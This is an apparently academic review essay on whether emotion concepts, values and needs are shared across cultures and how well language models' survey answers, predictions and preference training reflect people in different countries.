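Forced choice and free labelling have given different answers ever since Charles Darwin used both. When he asked people to describe photographs freely, they disagreed a great deal. He also sent 16 questions to Englishmen in eight parts of the world, who replied that they saw the same expressions there as at home. Ekman (1999), in *Facial expressions*, calls this sample very good and diverse even by modern standards. But Gendron and colleagues point out that Darwin's questions named the emotion he had in mind.

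A list of choices helps a person match faces to words by supplying a concept she might not have used on her own. She can also rule out faces she has already matched to other words, or settle for the least bad option. She may also match a face to a situation without thinking of an emotion, for example by choosing a wide-eyed face for somebody looking at a wild pig.

Guessing raises the scores too. The usual correction subtracts the chance score from the actual score and divides the result by 1 minus the chance score. On the hardest Hadza trials, this lowers the score from 0.64 to (0.64 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.28, and the Americans' score from 0.87 to 0.74. The corrected scores are close to the free-labelling scores of 0.24 and 0.73, which suggests that most of the disagreement between the methods comes from guessing and differences in valence.

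The match is partly a coincidence, though, because the methods still give different results for particular emotions. Only 7 percent of the Hadza called the gasp frightened, but as a group they picked it out well when they heard a story about fear, so they may recognise some expressions they would not name. They readily called the scowl angry, but when they heard a story about anger they often failed to choose it over another unpleasant face, perhaps because their word for anger fits both.

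Free labelling can also go wrong, because translators may miss a synonym or participants may not realise what kind of answer the researcher wants. Ekman (1993) notes that another psychologist, Carroll Izard, let people choose their own words and still found agreement across cultures for most emotions. But Izard's participants came from literate societies, where they could have picked up the same conventions.

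Gendron and colleagues count eleven experiments on small-scale societies between 2008 and their own. Four supported universal expressions, and three of those four used forced choice. This fits the idea that the method affects the results, but some forced-choice studies also found large differences between cultures. Free labelling is unlikely to explain the low Trobriand scores, since the children only had to point.

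### One word for several feelings

Dictionaries let researchers compare far more societies than they could visit. Many languages use one word for several concepts, which linguists call colexification. For example, English "sorry" can express regret for something you did or sympathy for somebody's loss. Languages tend to colexify concepts that their speakers see as related, so "water" and "sea" share a word more often than "water" and "sun".

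Jackson, Watts and colleagues, in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), looked for words that name more than one emotion in 2,474 languages. The Persian word *ænduh* means both grief and regret. In a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* means both grief and anxiety. A bilingual dictionary could translate both words as "grief", and a helper who relied on it might ask both speakers about a death. But the Persian speaker may regret how she treated her sister, and the Dargwa speaker may be anxious about a son who hasn't come home. Usually the rest of what they say will show which emotion they mean, but a short message to a chatbot may not.

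The researchers took 24 emotion concepts and drew a network for each of 20 language families, linking two concepts whenever a language in the family had one word for both. They then split each network into clusters of closely linked concepts. To compare two families, they checked for every pair of concepts whether both families put the pair in the same cluster or both kept it apart. The adjusted Rand index turns this into a score:

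(agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

The score is 1 if the clusters are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than random clusters would. The average for emotion was 0.09. Colour concepts scored 0.35, so the low score for emotion cannot be entirely due to the way people compile dictionaries. Some networks have few links, which can lower the score artificially, but a stricter comparison still gave 0.22 for emotion and 0.41 for colour.

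Anxiety is grouped with fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Asia and with grief and regret in the Austroasiatic ones. Anger is grouped with envy in the language family that includes Dargwa, and with hate and pride in the Austronesian family. Language families that are closer together have somewhat more similar clusters, as one would expect if people learn emotion concepts from their ancestors and neighbours. But the correlation between distance and similarity is weak (−0.26), so distance accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in similarity.

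Despite these differences, the language families had a common structure. Jackson and colleagues tested how well six qualities of emotions predicted the clusters, including how sociable the emotions are and how certain or dominant they make a person feel. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse, and arousal was the best in the other six. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom shared a cluster, though some Austronesian languages have a single word for pity and love. Lutz reported something similar about *fago* on Ifaluk, where people speak an Austronesian language.

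Using one word for two feelings does not prove that people confuse them. English speakers use "sorry" for both regret over a crime and pity for a widow, but they know which one they feel. The study therefore shows more about which feelings people associate than about what they feel. This limitation matters less for a language model than for a psychologist, because the model, like the study, has to work from words.

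### The best evidence for shared categories

Voices may provide a better test than faces, since a scream affects people more directly than a raised eyebrow does. *Vocal communication across cultures* (Bryant, 2022) reviews an experiment in which Disa Sauter and colleagues told Himba and British listeners short stories, checked that they had understood the emotion, and played them two sounds. Each group could pick out the other's sounds for anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, among other emotions.

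Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, did not get the same result. Their Himba listeners succeeded only when one sound was pleasant and the other was not. When listeners had to name the feeling themselves, only laughter and giggling produced much agreement. But a reanalysis of Sauter's data found that her listeners had not relied on differences in pleasantness.

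Bryant mostly sides with Sauter. He points out that Gendron's team did not check whether listeners had understood the stories, and that 69 percent of the Himba's free labels did not answer the question. Some of the sounds were also poor, since even Americans recognised triumph only 5 percent of the time. The team replies that telling listeners a story until they understand it, then playing them one example after another, may teach them the category. To support this, they invented sounds for feelings with no single word in English, Chinese or Hadza, such as the urge to squeeze something cute. Listeners from all three groups matched several of these sounds to the right story. Bryant objects that a high squeal suits a story about something cute, so listeners may not have needed to learn anything.

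He prefers tests in which the correct answer does not depend on a theory. In one, English speakers looked at photographs of emotional faces and tried to express the same emotion with their voices. Shuar villagers in the Amazon then heard each recording and chose which of two faces the speaker had been looking at. They did better than chance for anger, fear, happiness and sadness. This is good evidence that some of the connection between faces and voices is universal, although it does not show that the Shuar divide up feelings as English speakers do.

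Bryant also describes a meta-analysis of 37 studies of emotion in voices. People recognised emotions across cultures, but they did better with their own group and worse the further the speaker's culture was from theirs. Cultural distance seems to reduce understanding between humans, at least for voices, which makes it more plausible that it also reduces models' understanding of people.

The most ambitious case for shared fine-grained emotion categories comes from machine learning. Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to study 16 kinds of facial expression in millions of videos, and found that each occurred in much the same social situations around the world. The software had learned from the judgements of people in a single culture, so the findings could show that faces those people would call amused appeared in similar situations everywhere, but not how local people interpreted them.

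Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), with Cowen as senior author, tried to fix this in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*. In China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela, 5,833 people copied facial expressions in front of a webcam and rated what each meant, choosing from 48 terms in their own country's version of the survey. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each country's ratings from the copies. Because people of all ages and appearances had copied each expression, the network had to rely on facial movements. The training did not link the Amharic or Chinese word for "joy" to the English one, so the results could have shown that a face meant joy in one country and sadness in another.

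Brooks and colleagues found 28 distinct kinds of meaning, with strong evidence that 21 of them are universal. For 12, including anger, boredom, fear and pain, people in all six countries used direct translations of the same word. Valence and arousal alone can't easily explain this. Brooks and colleagues also argue that small experiments make emotion look simpler than it is, and the Trobriand study illustrates the problem. Valence and arousal accounted for 98 percent of the pattern in the children's answers, but an analysis of five words and six faces could have found four dimensions at most.

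But all the participants had a webcam and an internet connection, and in three of the six countries they used English terms. They were more like chatbot users than like the Hadza. The study therefore supports shared categories among people who are online, but it can't show whether they were born with the categories or learned them from the same films and websites. A face is also hard to interpret on its own. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) gives the example of a friend who scowls when asked about the weather. The scowl could mean that it is raining or that she is still upset about yesterday's argument.

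The evidence that emotional expressions are universal is stronger in studies of the faces people make than in studies of the faces they recognise. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 articles and concluded that expressions are largely universal, with cultural variations. For example, the expressions athletes made after winning or losing a match at the 2004 Olympics were similar across countries. In another study, Japanese students who watched a stressful film smiled to hide their feelings when a high-status experimenter was in the room, but Americans did not. Most of the studies compared Americans or Europeans with East Asians, so they reveal little about small-scale societies. Bryant complains that researchers also tend to ignore the majority of the world's people, who live neither in places like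 a Boston suburb nor in small-scale societies like the Hadza.

### What to expect of language models

If people write about their feelings roughly as they sort faces and use emotion words, a model trained mainly on English should be able to infer whether almost anyone is describing something pleasant or unpleasant. It should usually be able to infer how agitated they are too, though the evidence for this is weaker because arousal did not help the Hadza. The extra mistakes it makes with people far from its training populations should mostly be confusions between feelings that are similar in both pleasantness and arousal. For example, it might mistake a Persian speaker's regret about a quarrel with a living brother for grief, and offer condolences.

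A test in which a model only has to distinguish joy from sorrow would miss many such mistakes. The Hadza scored 10 percentage points lower than the Americans when the faces differed in valence and arousal, and 23 points lower when the faces differed in neither. If models follow the same pattern, the gap between populations should grow as the possible answers become more alike. But if Brooks and colleagues are right about shared categories, the gap should hardly grow for people who spend much of their time online.

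## Comparing models' survey answers with those of people in different countries

Surveys are a convenient way to compare AI models with people because interviewers have already put the same questions to people in dozens of countries. The best-known, the World Values Survey, covers religion, family, politics, trust and many other topics. A researcher can put its questions to a model and see which country's answers are closest to the model's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies that used surveys to examine models' values. The results are only indirect evidence of understanding, because the questions don't test whether a model knows what somebody means by a heavy chest.

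### "Which Humans?"

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues gave the survey to GPT, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, surveyed between mid-2017 and early 2022. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they collected 1,000 answers per question, roughly as many as a national survey does. The cleaned data had 262 variables.

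They first grouped the nations and GPT by how similar their answers were. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. But GPT's answers did not exactly match Americans' answers, since on two of the 20 main patterns in the data it was an outlier compared with all the human populations.

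For the main analysis, the researchers scored each nation's similarity to GPT by correlating its average answers to every question with GPT's. They then compared these scores with the nations' cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 nations. The correlation was −0.70, so distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity (0.70 squared is 0.49).

Similarity was even more closely related to income per person and to the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.85 for each), and about as closely related to the share of people online (0.69). So GPT may have resembled people in rich countries with widespread internet access more than people who are culturally close to Americans. The two groups overlap so much that we can't tell from 49 data points whether this is true.

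The abstract links the figure of −0.70 to GPT's "performance on cognitive psychological tasks", but according to the results section, it comes from survey answers about values, politics and social attitudes. Calling this a decline in performance makes it sound like a loss of skill, when the answers are opinions on subjects such as abortion.

The paper also included two psychological tasks, but the −0.70 came from neither. In the first, GPT had to choose the two most closely related words in each of 20 sets of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". Pairing hair with beard groups them by category, while pairing hair with shampoo groups them by use. WEIRD people tend to pair words by category, and so did GPT. Of 31 human populations, its answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Neither pairing is wrong, though, and the task did not require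 GPT to predict how other people would pair the words.

The second task came closer to that. Psychologists often ask people to complete sentences beginning "I am". WEIRD people tend to mention personal traits, such as being athletic, while others more often mention their relatives and roles. Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence, and it mostly listed personal traits. This is probably wrong as a description of the average human. But the request was in English and named no country, so GPT may have described the average person who would write such a request.

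### How to calculate cultural distance

The distances came from Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, who borrowed a formula from genetics. Biologists use the fixation index to measure how much two populations differ in their gene variants. Muthukrishna and colleagues treated each survey question as a place in the genome and each possible answer as a variant. For two populations of equal size, the distance on one question is

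(D<sub>all</sub> − D<sub>within</sub>) / D<sub>all</sub>

where D<sub>all</sub> is the chance that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and D<sub>within</sub> is the chance that two people from the same population do.

Suppose a third of the people in one country say yes to a question and two thirds of those in another country do. Half of the combined population says yes, so two people drawn from it disagree half the time. Two people from the same country disagree with a probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The distance between the countries on this question is (1/2 − 4/9) / (1/2), or about 0.11. It would be 0 if the same share of people said yes in both countries, and 1 if everybody in one said yes and everybody in the other said no. The overall distance is the average over all the questions. The scale isn't linear, so a distance of 0.6 is not twice as great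 as one of 0.3.

The formula uses the whole spread of answers, which an average can hide. Brazil and Turkey, for example, score 38 and 37 on a popular scale of individualism, but Brazilians differ from one another more than Turks do. The results don't seem to depend much on the formula. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained programs to identify people's countries from their survey answers, and used the programs to calculate distances from the United States and China that replicated earlier ones.

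A more serious problem is that Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the distances from the 2005 to 2014 rounds of the World Values Survey, and Atari and colleagues took their similarity scores from the next round. Imagine that GPT had simply copied the average American's answers. Its similarity to each nation would then equal America's similarity to that nation, which falls with distance from America almost by definition. The correlation of −0.70 is still informative, because a model that answered like the average Pakistani would not have produced it. But it only locates GPT's usual answers near America's. It can't show that GPT's grasp of people fades with distance, since the survey questions did not ask GPT about other people. (A regression on cultural distance could test that if researchers replaced the similarity score with a count of correct inferences.)

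### Later models

Newer models still lean the same way when the prompt doesn't name a country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses answers to ten survey questions to locate countries on two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival (concern with economic and physical security) to self-expression, which includes tolerance and political participation. All five models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

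Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated this with twelve models, including several from China and one built for Arabic. Two models refused to answer so many questions that the researchers could not place them on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half. *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, published in December 2025, likewise reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

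Not every model leans this way. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gave eight models a different questionnaire, designed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, and compared their answers with those of six countries. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were closest to the United States. But GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, which is hard to explain by the amount of Iranian text on the web. With only six countries and 24 questions, some of these matches may be due to chance.

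Some researchers doubt that a model should resemble everyone. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested five models, all now old, for survey answers that conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages and was the least WEIRD of the five, gave such answers 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.9 percent for GPT-4. The researchers concluded that representing more cultures increases the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs.

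Their numbers offer only limited support for this. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, had a violation rate of 13.9 percent, almost the same as Qwen, one of the least WEIRD, at 14.0 percent. Three AI models decided by majority vote which answers were violations, and they were wrong in about 9 percent of the cases that people checked. An error rate that high could easily produce differences of two to four points.

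The worry is reasonable, though. Zhou and colleagues note that 91 percent of New Zealanders but only 23 percent of Tajikistanis said that a man is never justified in beating his wife. A chatbot that shared the majority's view would not help a woman in Tajikistan whose husband beats her, but one that could predict how her mother-in-law would react if she left might help her a good deal.

### Asking a model for another country's view

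A model that answers surveys like a Dutch person by default may still be able to predict how Ethiopians would answer. Its default answers only show what it produces when the prompt doesn't specify whose opinion to give, so testing this ability requires asking the model how Ethiopians would answer.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared survey answers from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus with those of people in 40 countries. For each question on the Inglehart–Welzel map, the model estimated what share of a population would choose each answer. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position on the map. When the prompt named the country, the distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24 units, a reduction of 61 to 71 percent depending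 on the model.

This is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the models' default position was a poor starting point. Someone who knew nothing about individual countries could place them all in the middle of the map and miss by only 0.40 units on average. The models' error was about 40 to 62 percent smaller than that, so they still clearly knew a lot about how countries differ.

The models placed Iran most accurately, with an average error of 0.09, and Thailand least accurately, at 0.40, so the remaining errors also did not simply grow with distance from the West. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries with the largest errors. A shortage of online text is unlikely to explain the errors for Japan. The 40 countries included Nigeria and Zimbabwe but not Ethiopia.

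Other studies found much smaller improvements. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) asked four models 101 survey questions and compared several ways of indicating a country. Some prompts only put the question in the local language. Others, taking Jordan as an example, had the user mention being from Jordan, told the model to answer as a Jordanian, or asked it to predict a Jordanian's answer. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual English answer and the human answers each method closed. A minus sign means that the gap widened.

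| Share of the gap closed (percent) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −1 | −3 | 3 | −11 |
| User mentions their country | 2 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| Persona prompt | 9 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| Prediction of someone's answer | 21 | 6 | 20 | 11 |

Prompting in the local language alone hardly helped. An earlier study, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), simulated surveys in Egypt and the United States and found that both the language of the prompt and the languages in a model's training text affected how well it matched people there. In the newer comparison, models built for particular languages did no better. When Jais, which was developed for Arabic, had to predict Arab respondents' answers, its own answers moved slightly further from theirs, whereas those of all four general models moved closer.

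Prediction worked best for three of the four models, and for Claude it did no worse than role play. This fits the distinction between resembling people and knowing about them. Asking a model to answer as a Jordanian mixes what it knows about Jordan with how it usually talks, while asking it to predict Jordanians' answers makes it clear that only the knowledge matters.

The scoring partly explains why even the best figure was only 21 percent. Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer from the model with the whole range of answers in a country. If Jordanians split evenly between yes and no, either answer matches only half of them, so even a model that knew the exact split would leave a large gap. Daryani and colleagues avoided this by asking models for percentages. They also used newer models and only ten questions, several on subjects such as religion, where Wedgwood and colleagues found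 that models adjust most easily. Models did worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated it in India and underestimated it in China.

Naming a country in the prompt can also make a model's answers match that country's people less closely. Tao and colleagues found that it improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries with the GPT-4 models, but not for the rest. In Luther and Brown's study, it brought seven of eight models closer to the six countries overall, but the match with France worsened by about 14 percent. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to those of people in the United States than to those of people in France. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better prompts, which beat handwritten ones in most settings.

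The models' knowledge is also out of date. In Daryani and colleagues' study, each model's answers about a country were on average closest to survey results from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest ones, and adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. In the ten countries where survey results had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced between 45 and 68 percent of the change. A young woman in a country that is quickly becoming more secular might therefore get advice better suited to the country as it was several years ago.

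### Answers that change with the wording

If a trivial change to a question alters a model's answer, the answer may reveal little about the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reversed the order of the options on 180 survey questions, or required a number instead of words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

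They also re-examined a report that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed preferences when they made it choose between saving people in two countries, but when they added an option for no preference, it chose that option every time. A researcher who used only one of these formats could have concluded that GPT-4o was prejudiced or that it was perfectly fair, depending on the format.

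Khan and colleagues also found prompts for specific countries unreliable. With one standard prompt, the models' answers were about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With an automatically improved prompt, they were still almost twice as far. Some of this gap is probably an artefact, because a model that has to choose one option can't exactly match a country's average when it falls between two.

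The tone of a question can also change a model's answers. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked the same questions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, one model moved by 2.4 units on their version of the map, about the distance between some countries, while another moved by only 0.1. They also compared how much each model's answers varied across repeats and rewordings with how much the models differed from each other. The variation within a model was larger in 42 percent of the cases.

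That is a good reason to ignore rankings of which model is most American. It is a weaker objection to the finding that models lean towards Western values, because Nguyen and Ahmad defined the signal as the differences between models. If every model leaned the same way, those differences would be small and the noise would seem large by comparison. All ten models they could place were on the same side of the map.

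How a model picks its words can affect its answers even more than the wording of the question. Libovický tested a small model called Mistral, which explained its reasoning before answering. When it picked words with some randomness, as chatbots normally do, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as other Western countries' are. When it always picked the most likely next word, its answers were nearly three times as far from Americans' as Germany's are from Iran's.

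Defenders of surveys can reply that people's answers also depend on the wording of the question and the order of the options, and that social scientists deal with this by varying both. Models may be steadier when they estimate what percentage of people hold a view. Daryani and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewording the prompt left such estimates almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.96, though a high correlation would not reveal a shift of all the estimates in one direction. Greater steadiness is plausible here because the share of Ethiopians who consider God important is a fact, while a model may have no settled opinion of its own about God. Khan and colleagues say their results do not make cultural evaluation fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before running an experiment, so that they can't pick the format that gives the most striking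 result.

### From a national average to one person

All these studies use nations to represent cultures. A shopkeeper in Nairobi and a herder in the far north of Kenya count towards the same average, which may not describe either of them. The usual defence is that few surveys have large enough samples of smaller groups. But the fixation index works for regions or social classes as well as for nations, and Muthukrishna and colleagues used it to show that the United States is relatively homogeneous. A model that treated all Americans as alike would therefore make fewer mistakes than one that treated everyone in a more varied country as alike. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses a survey of 29 European countries and Israel to compare models with people from different social backgrounds as well as different countries.

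Even an accurate national average is only a start towards understanding one person. Knowing her country helps, but usually less than asking her. In the two countries where a third and two thirds of people say yes, a model that knows these figures and guesses the majority answer for everyone will be wrong about one person in three. Without the figures, it would be wrong about one in two.

To do better, a model has to infer one thing about a person from another. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in public life is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, and these connections vary between societies. Libovický tested whether models' answers are connected in the same way as people's. In the Mistral setup that matched Americans' average answers so well, the connections between answers differed more from the American pattern than those of any two human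 populations he compared differed from each other. He tested only small models, and he treated each conversation as one respondent, which is not how people use chatbots. But the result shows that a model can match a population's average answers without matching the connections between its members' opinions.

Larger models may well hold more of this information than their usual answers show. *The Culture Within* (2026) found that countries with similar representations inside models also tended to have similar survey answers, even among pairs of countries that were equally far apart and in the same part of the world. That makes it harder to argue that models lack the relevant knowledge just because they talk like Americans. A survey of values can't show whether they use that knowledge when a woman writes that she is tired, without saying where she lives.

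## What people in different countries need and want from AI

People who disagree about God and abortion may still need the same things. A widow in the Netherlands and a widow in Kenya both need food, a safe place to sleep and company. If needs are shared, a model that has learned what helps Americans can roughly predict what would help anyone, and only has to infer what a particular person lacks.

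### Evidence that basic needs are shared

In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener used polls from 123 countries to look for needs that people share. In every region, people who had enough food, safety, company, respect and independence tended to report higher well-being. Satisfaction with life was most closely related to basics such as food and shelter, while pleasant feelings were most closely related to company and respect.

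According to self-determination theory's shorter list, everybody needs autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (being close to other people). *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe* (Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory on survey answers that 48,550 people in 27 European countries gave in 2012 and 2013. Overall satisfaction of the three needs correlated at 0.53 with happiness, 0.46 with life satisfaction and −0.46 with symptoms of depression. Household income correlated at only 0.22 with happiness. Need satisfaction was strongly related to well-being in all 27 countries.

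These correlations probably exaggerate how much the needs matter. A cheerful person may give positive answers to every question, and some of the questions overlap. One item about competence asks whether people feel accomplishment from what they do, and the item about meaning asks whether what they do is worthwhile. Happy people may also find it easier to make friends. Martela and colleagues had predicted that the needs would matter about equally everywhere, but a statistical model that held the relationships equal across countries fitted the data much worse than one that let them vary. With so many respondents, though, fairly small differences between countries could have produced that result.

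Europe is also a poor place to test the objection that autonomy is a Western preoccupation. In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) found that satisfying basic psychological needs such as autonomy and relatedness predicted well-being equally in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being*, a study of older people in China and France, explains that critics who hold this view would expect autonomy to matter more to the well-being of Westerners and relatedness more to that of East Asians. In the four-country study, satisfying a need predicted well-being whether or not people said they wanted more of the thing in question, which suggests that asking people what they want is an unreliable way to learn what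 would do them good.

Comparisons like this only work if the questions mean the same thing in each language. Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, tested the most widely used questionnaire on 76,597 people in 32 countries. They found partial-to-strong measurement invariance across 22 languages, meaning the questions related to the underlying needs in broadly the same way. The respondents were taking part in an international survey about sex, so they may not be typical of their countries.

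But all these researchers chose the list of needs before they asked any questions. A questionnaire about autonomy, competence and relatedness can help them show that those three matter, but not discover that somebody also needs to make peace with a dead father. The questions also reflect assumptions about how people meet a need. Martela and colleagues measured relatedness partly by how many people a respondent could discuss intimate matters with. Someone from a society where people consider such talk rude might score low without being lonely.

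The needs may well be universal, as a defender of the theory can argue, with only the ways of meeting them varying. But that makes the needs less useful to a helper. The tired woman and the divorced man may both lack relatedness, yet he may want a therapist to talk to, while she may want her sister-in-law to take over the cooking without anyone mentioning why. Even with the universal list, a model still has to infer from her writing what help she wants.

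### What Claude users asked for

AI companies have begun asking their users directly what they want. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on the website of its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports answers from 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then asked about the hope behind each answer.

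Better or more meaningful work was the most common main wish, for 19 percent of people. Personal growth and emotional well-being followed at 14 percent, and help with organising life was just under that. Many people talked first about productivity and later about their families. For example, an office worker in Colombia was pleased that AI had let her cook with her mother instead of finishing tasks.

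What people wanted from AI differed somewhat by region. Learning was the main wish of 13 percent in South Asia, compared with 8 percent worldwide. East Asians were the most likely to want personal transformation (19 percent) and financial independence (15 percent, compared with 10 percent worldwide). People in Africa and Latin America were more interested than others in starting businesses, and North Americans were more interested in managing busy lives. Surveillance and privacy worried 17 percent of Western Europeans and 7 percent of East Asians.

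These differences are modest, but the categories may hide larger ones. East Asians often connected financial independence to family duties, and one Korean wanted money to care for ageing parents. An entrepreneur in Honduras wanted to relax while AI built his wealth. These two wishes fall into the same category but call for different advice.

Claude also classified the answers. If it understands some populations less well than others, it may have asked them worse follow-up questions and then misclassified their answers, and readers couldn't tell this from the percentages. Having people from each country check this work would help, especially for answers about feelings.

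The sample was also uneven, with about 23,000 people from North America and 15,000 from Western Europe but only about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa. Everyone in the sample already used Claude, which may be why 67 percent felt positive about AI overall. When Anthropic surveyed the American public, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The questions differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a company that interviews only its users will rarely hear from people who distrust it.

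### What people chose in PRISM

To learn what someone who wants emotional support would consider a supportive answer, researchers can show them several answers and ask which they prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They chose British and American samples that resembled the census in age, sex and ethnicity, and took roughly equal numbers from each region outside those two countries. Everyone had to speak English, and the full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

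Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the model they rated highest.

Before they started, participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 on average. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average, with a much wider spread. So people everywhere may want a helpful answer but disagree about what makes it helpful, such as whether an answer to a grieving son should mention God.

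The ranking of models changed with the region. One small model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of the regional changes are probably chance, because Kirk and colleagues also found that the order of the top ten models was very unstable in random samples of 100 people. The rest could mean that Africans and Asians want different things from a chatbot. The models date from 2023, so the ranking itself is now only of historical interest.

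Differences within a country were easier to see. When Americans saw their most popular model alongside up to three others, it was their first choice only 45 percent of the time. Averages can also hide which groups do badly. In one simulation, letting 100 white Americans pick a model for everyone worked well for the population as a whole, but non-white people were worse off than if a representative group had picked.

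### The range of answers models offer

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the answers AI models offer cover what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. The samples matched each country's population in age, gender, education and region, and people read the questions in their own languages.

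The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and showed each participant 20 of them. Every request came with an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model and three prepared answers. Most sets of prepared answers used the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For example, one answer might appeal to tradition, another to secular reasoning, and the third might balance the two.

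In all five countries, most people's choices averaged out near the middle of the map, but many people leaned clearly towards each corner. When the 21 tested models answered the same requests in English, their scores fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which covered only 41 percent of the participants. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional answers in Hindi.

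The contrast between participants and models is probably somewhat exaggerated. A participant's score on each scale came from perhaps seven choices, so someone who picked at random would often have seemed to lean one way. The models' scores were averages over about three times as many requests, which makes the models look more alike. The main analysis also left out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, which removed some evidence that people were happy with what models usually write. These problems don't explain why all 21 models were on the same side.

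### How ratings train a model

A company can turn such choices into training data by fitting a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

where r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The company adjusts the scores until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible, and then adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model but learn from the same comparisons.

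Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," and 60 percent of raters prefer a secular reply while 40 percent prefer one that mentions faith. The secular reply scores about 0.4 higher, since e<sup>0.4</sup> is roughly 60/40. If the reward model has no information about who the raters are, training pushes the chatbot towards the secular reply for everyone, including the 40 percent. The company could instead fit separate scores for different people, but it would need some information about each rater and enough of their choices to learn from.

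It also requires that raters see both replies. If none of the model's options mentions faith, a devout rater can only choose between secular answers, and her choices don't show what she wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four ordinary answers included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time. When they told a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the share rose to 60 percent.

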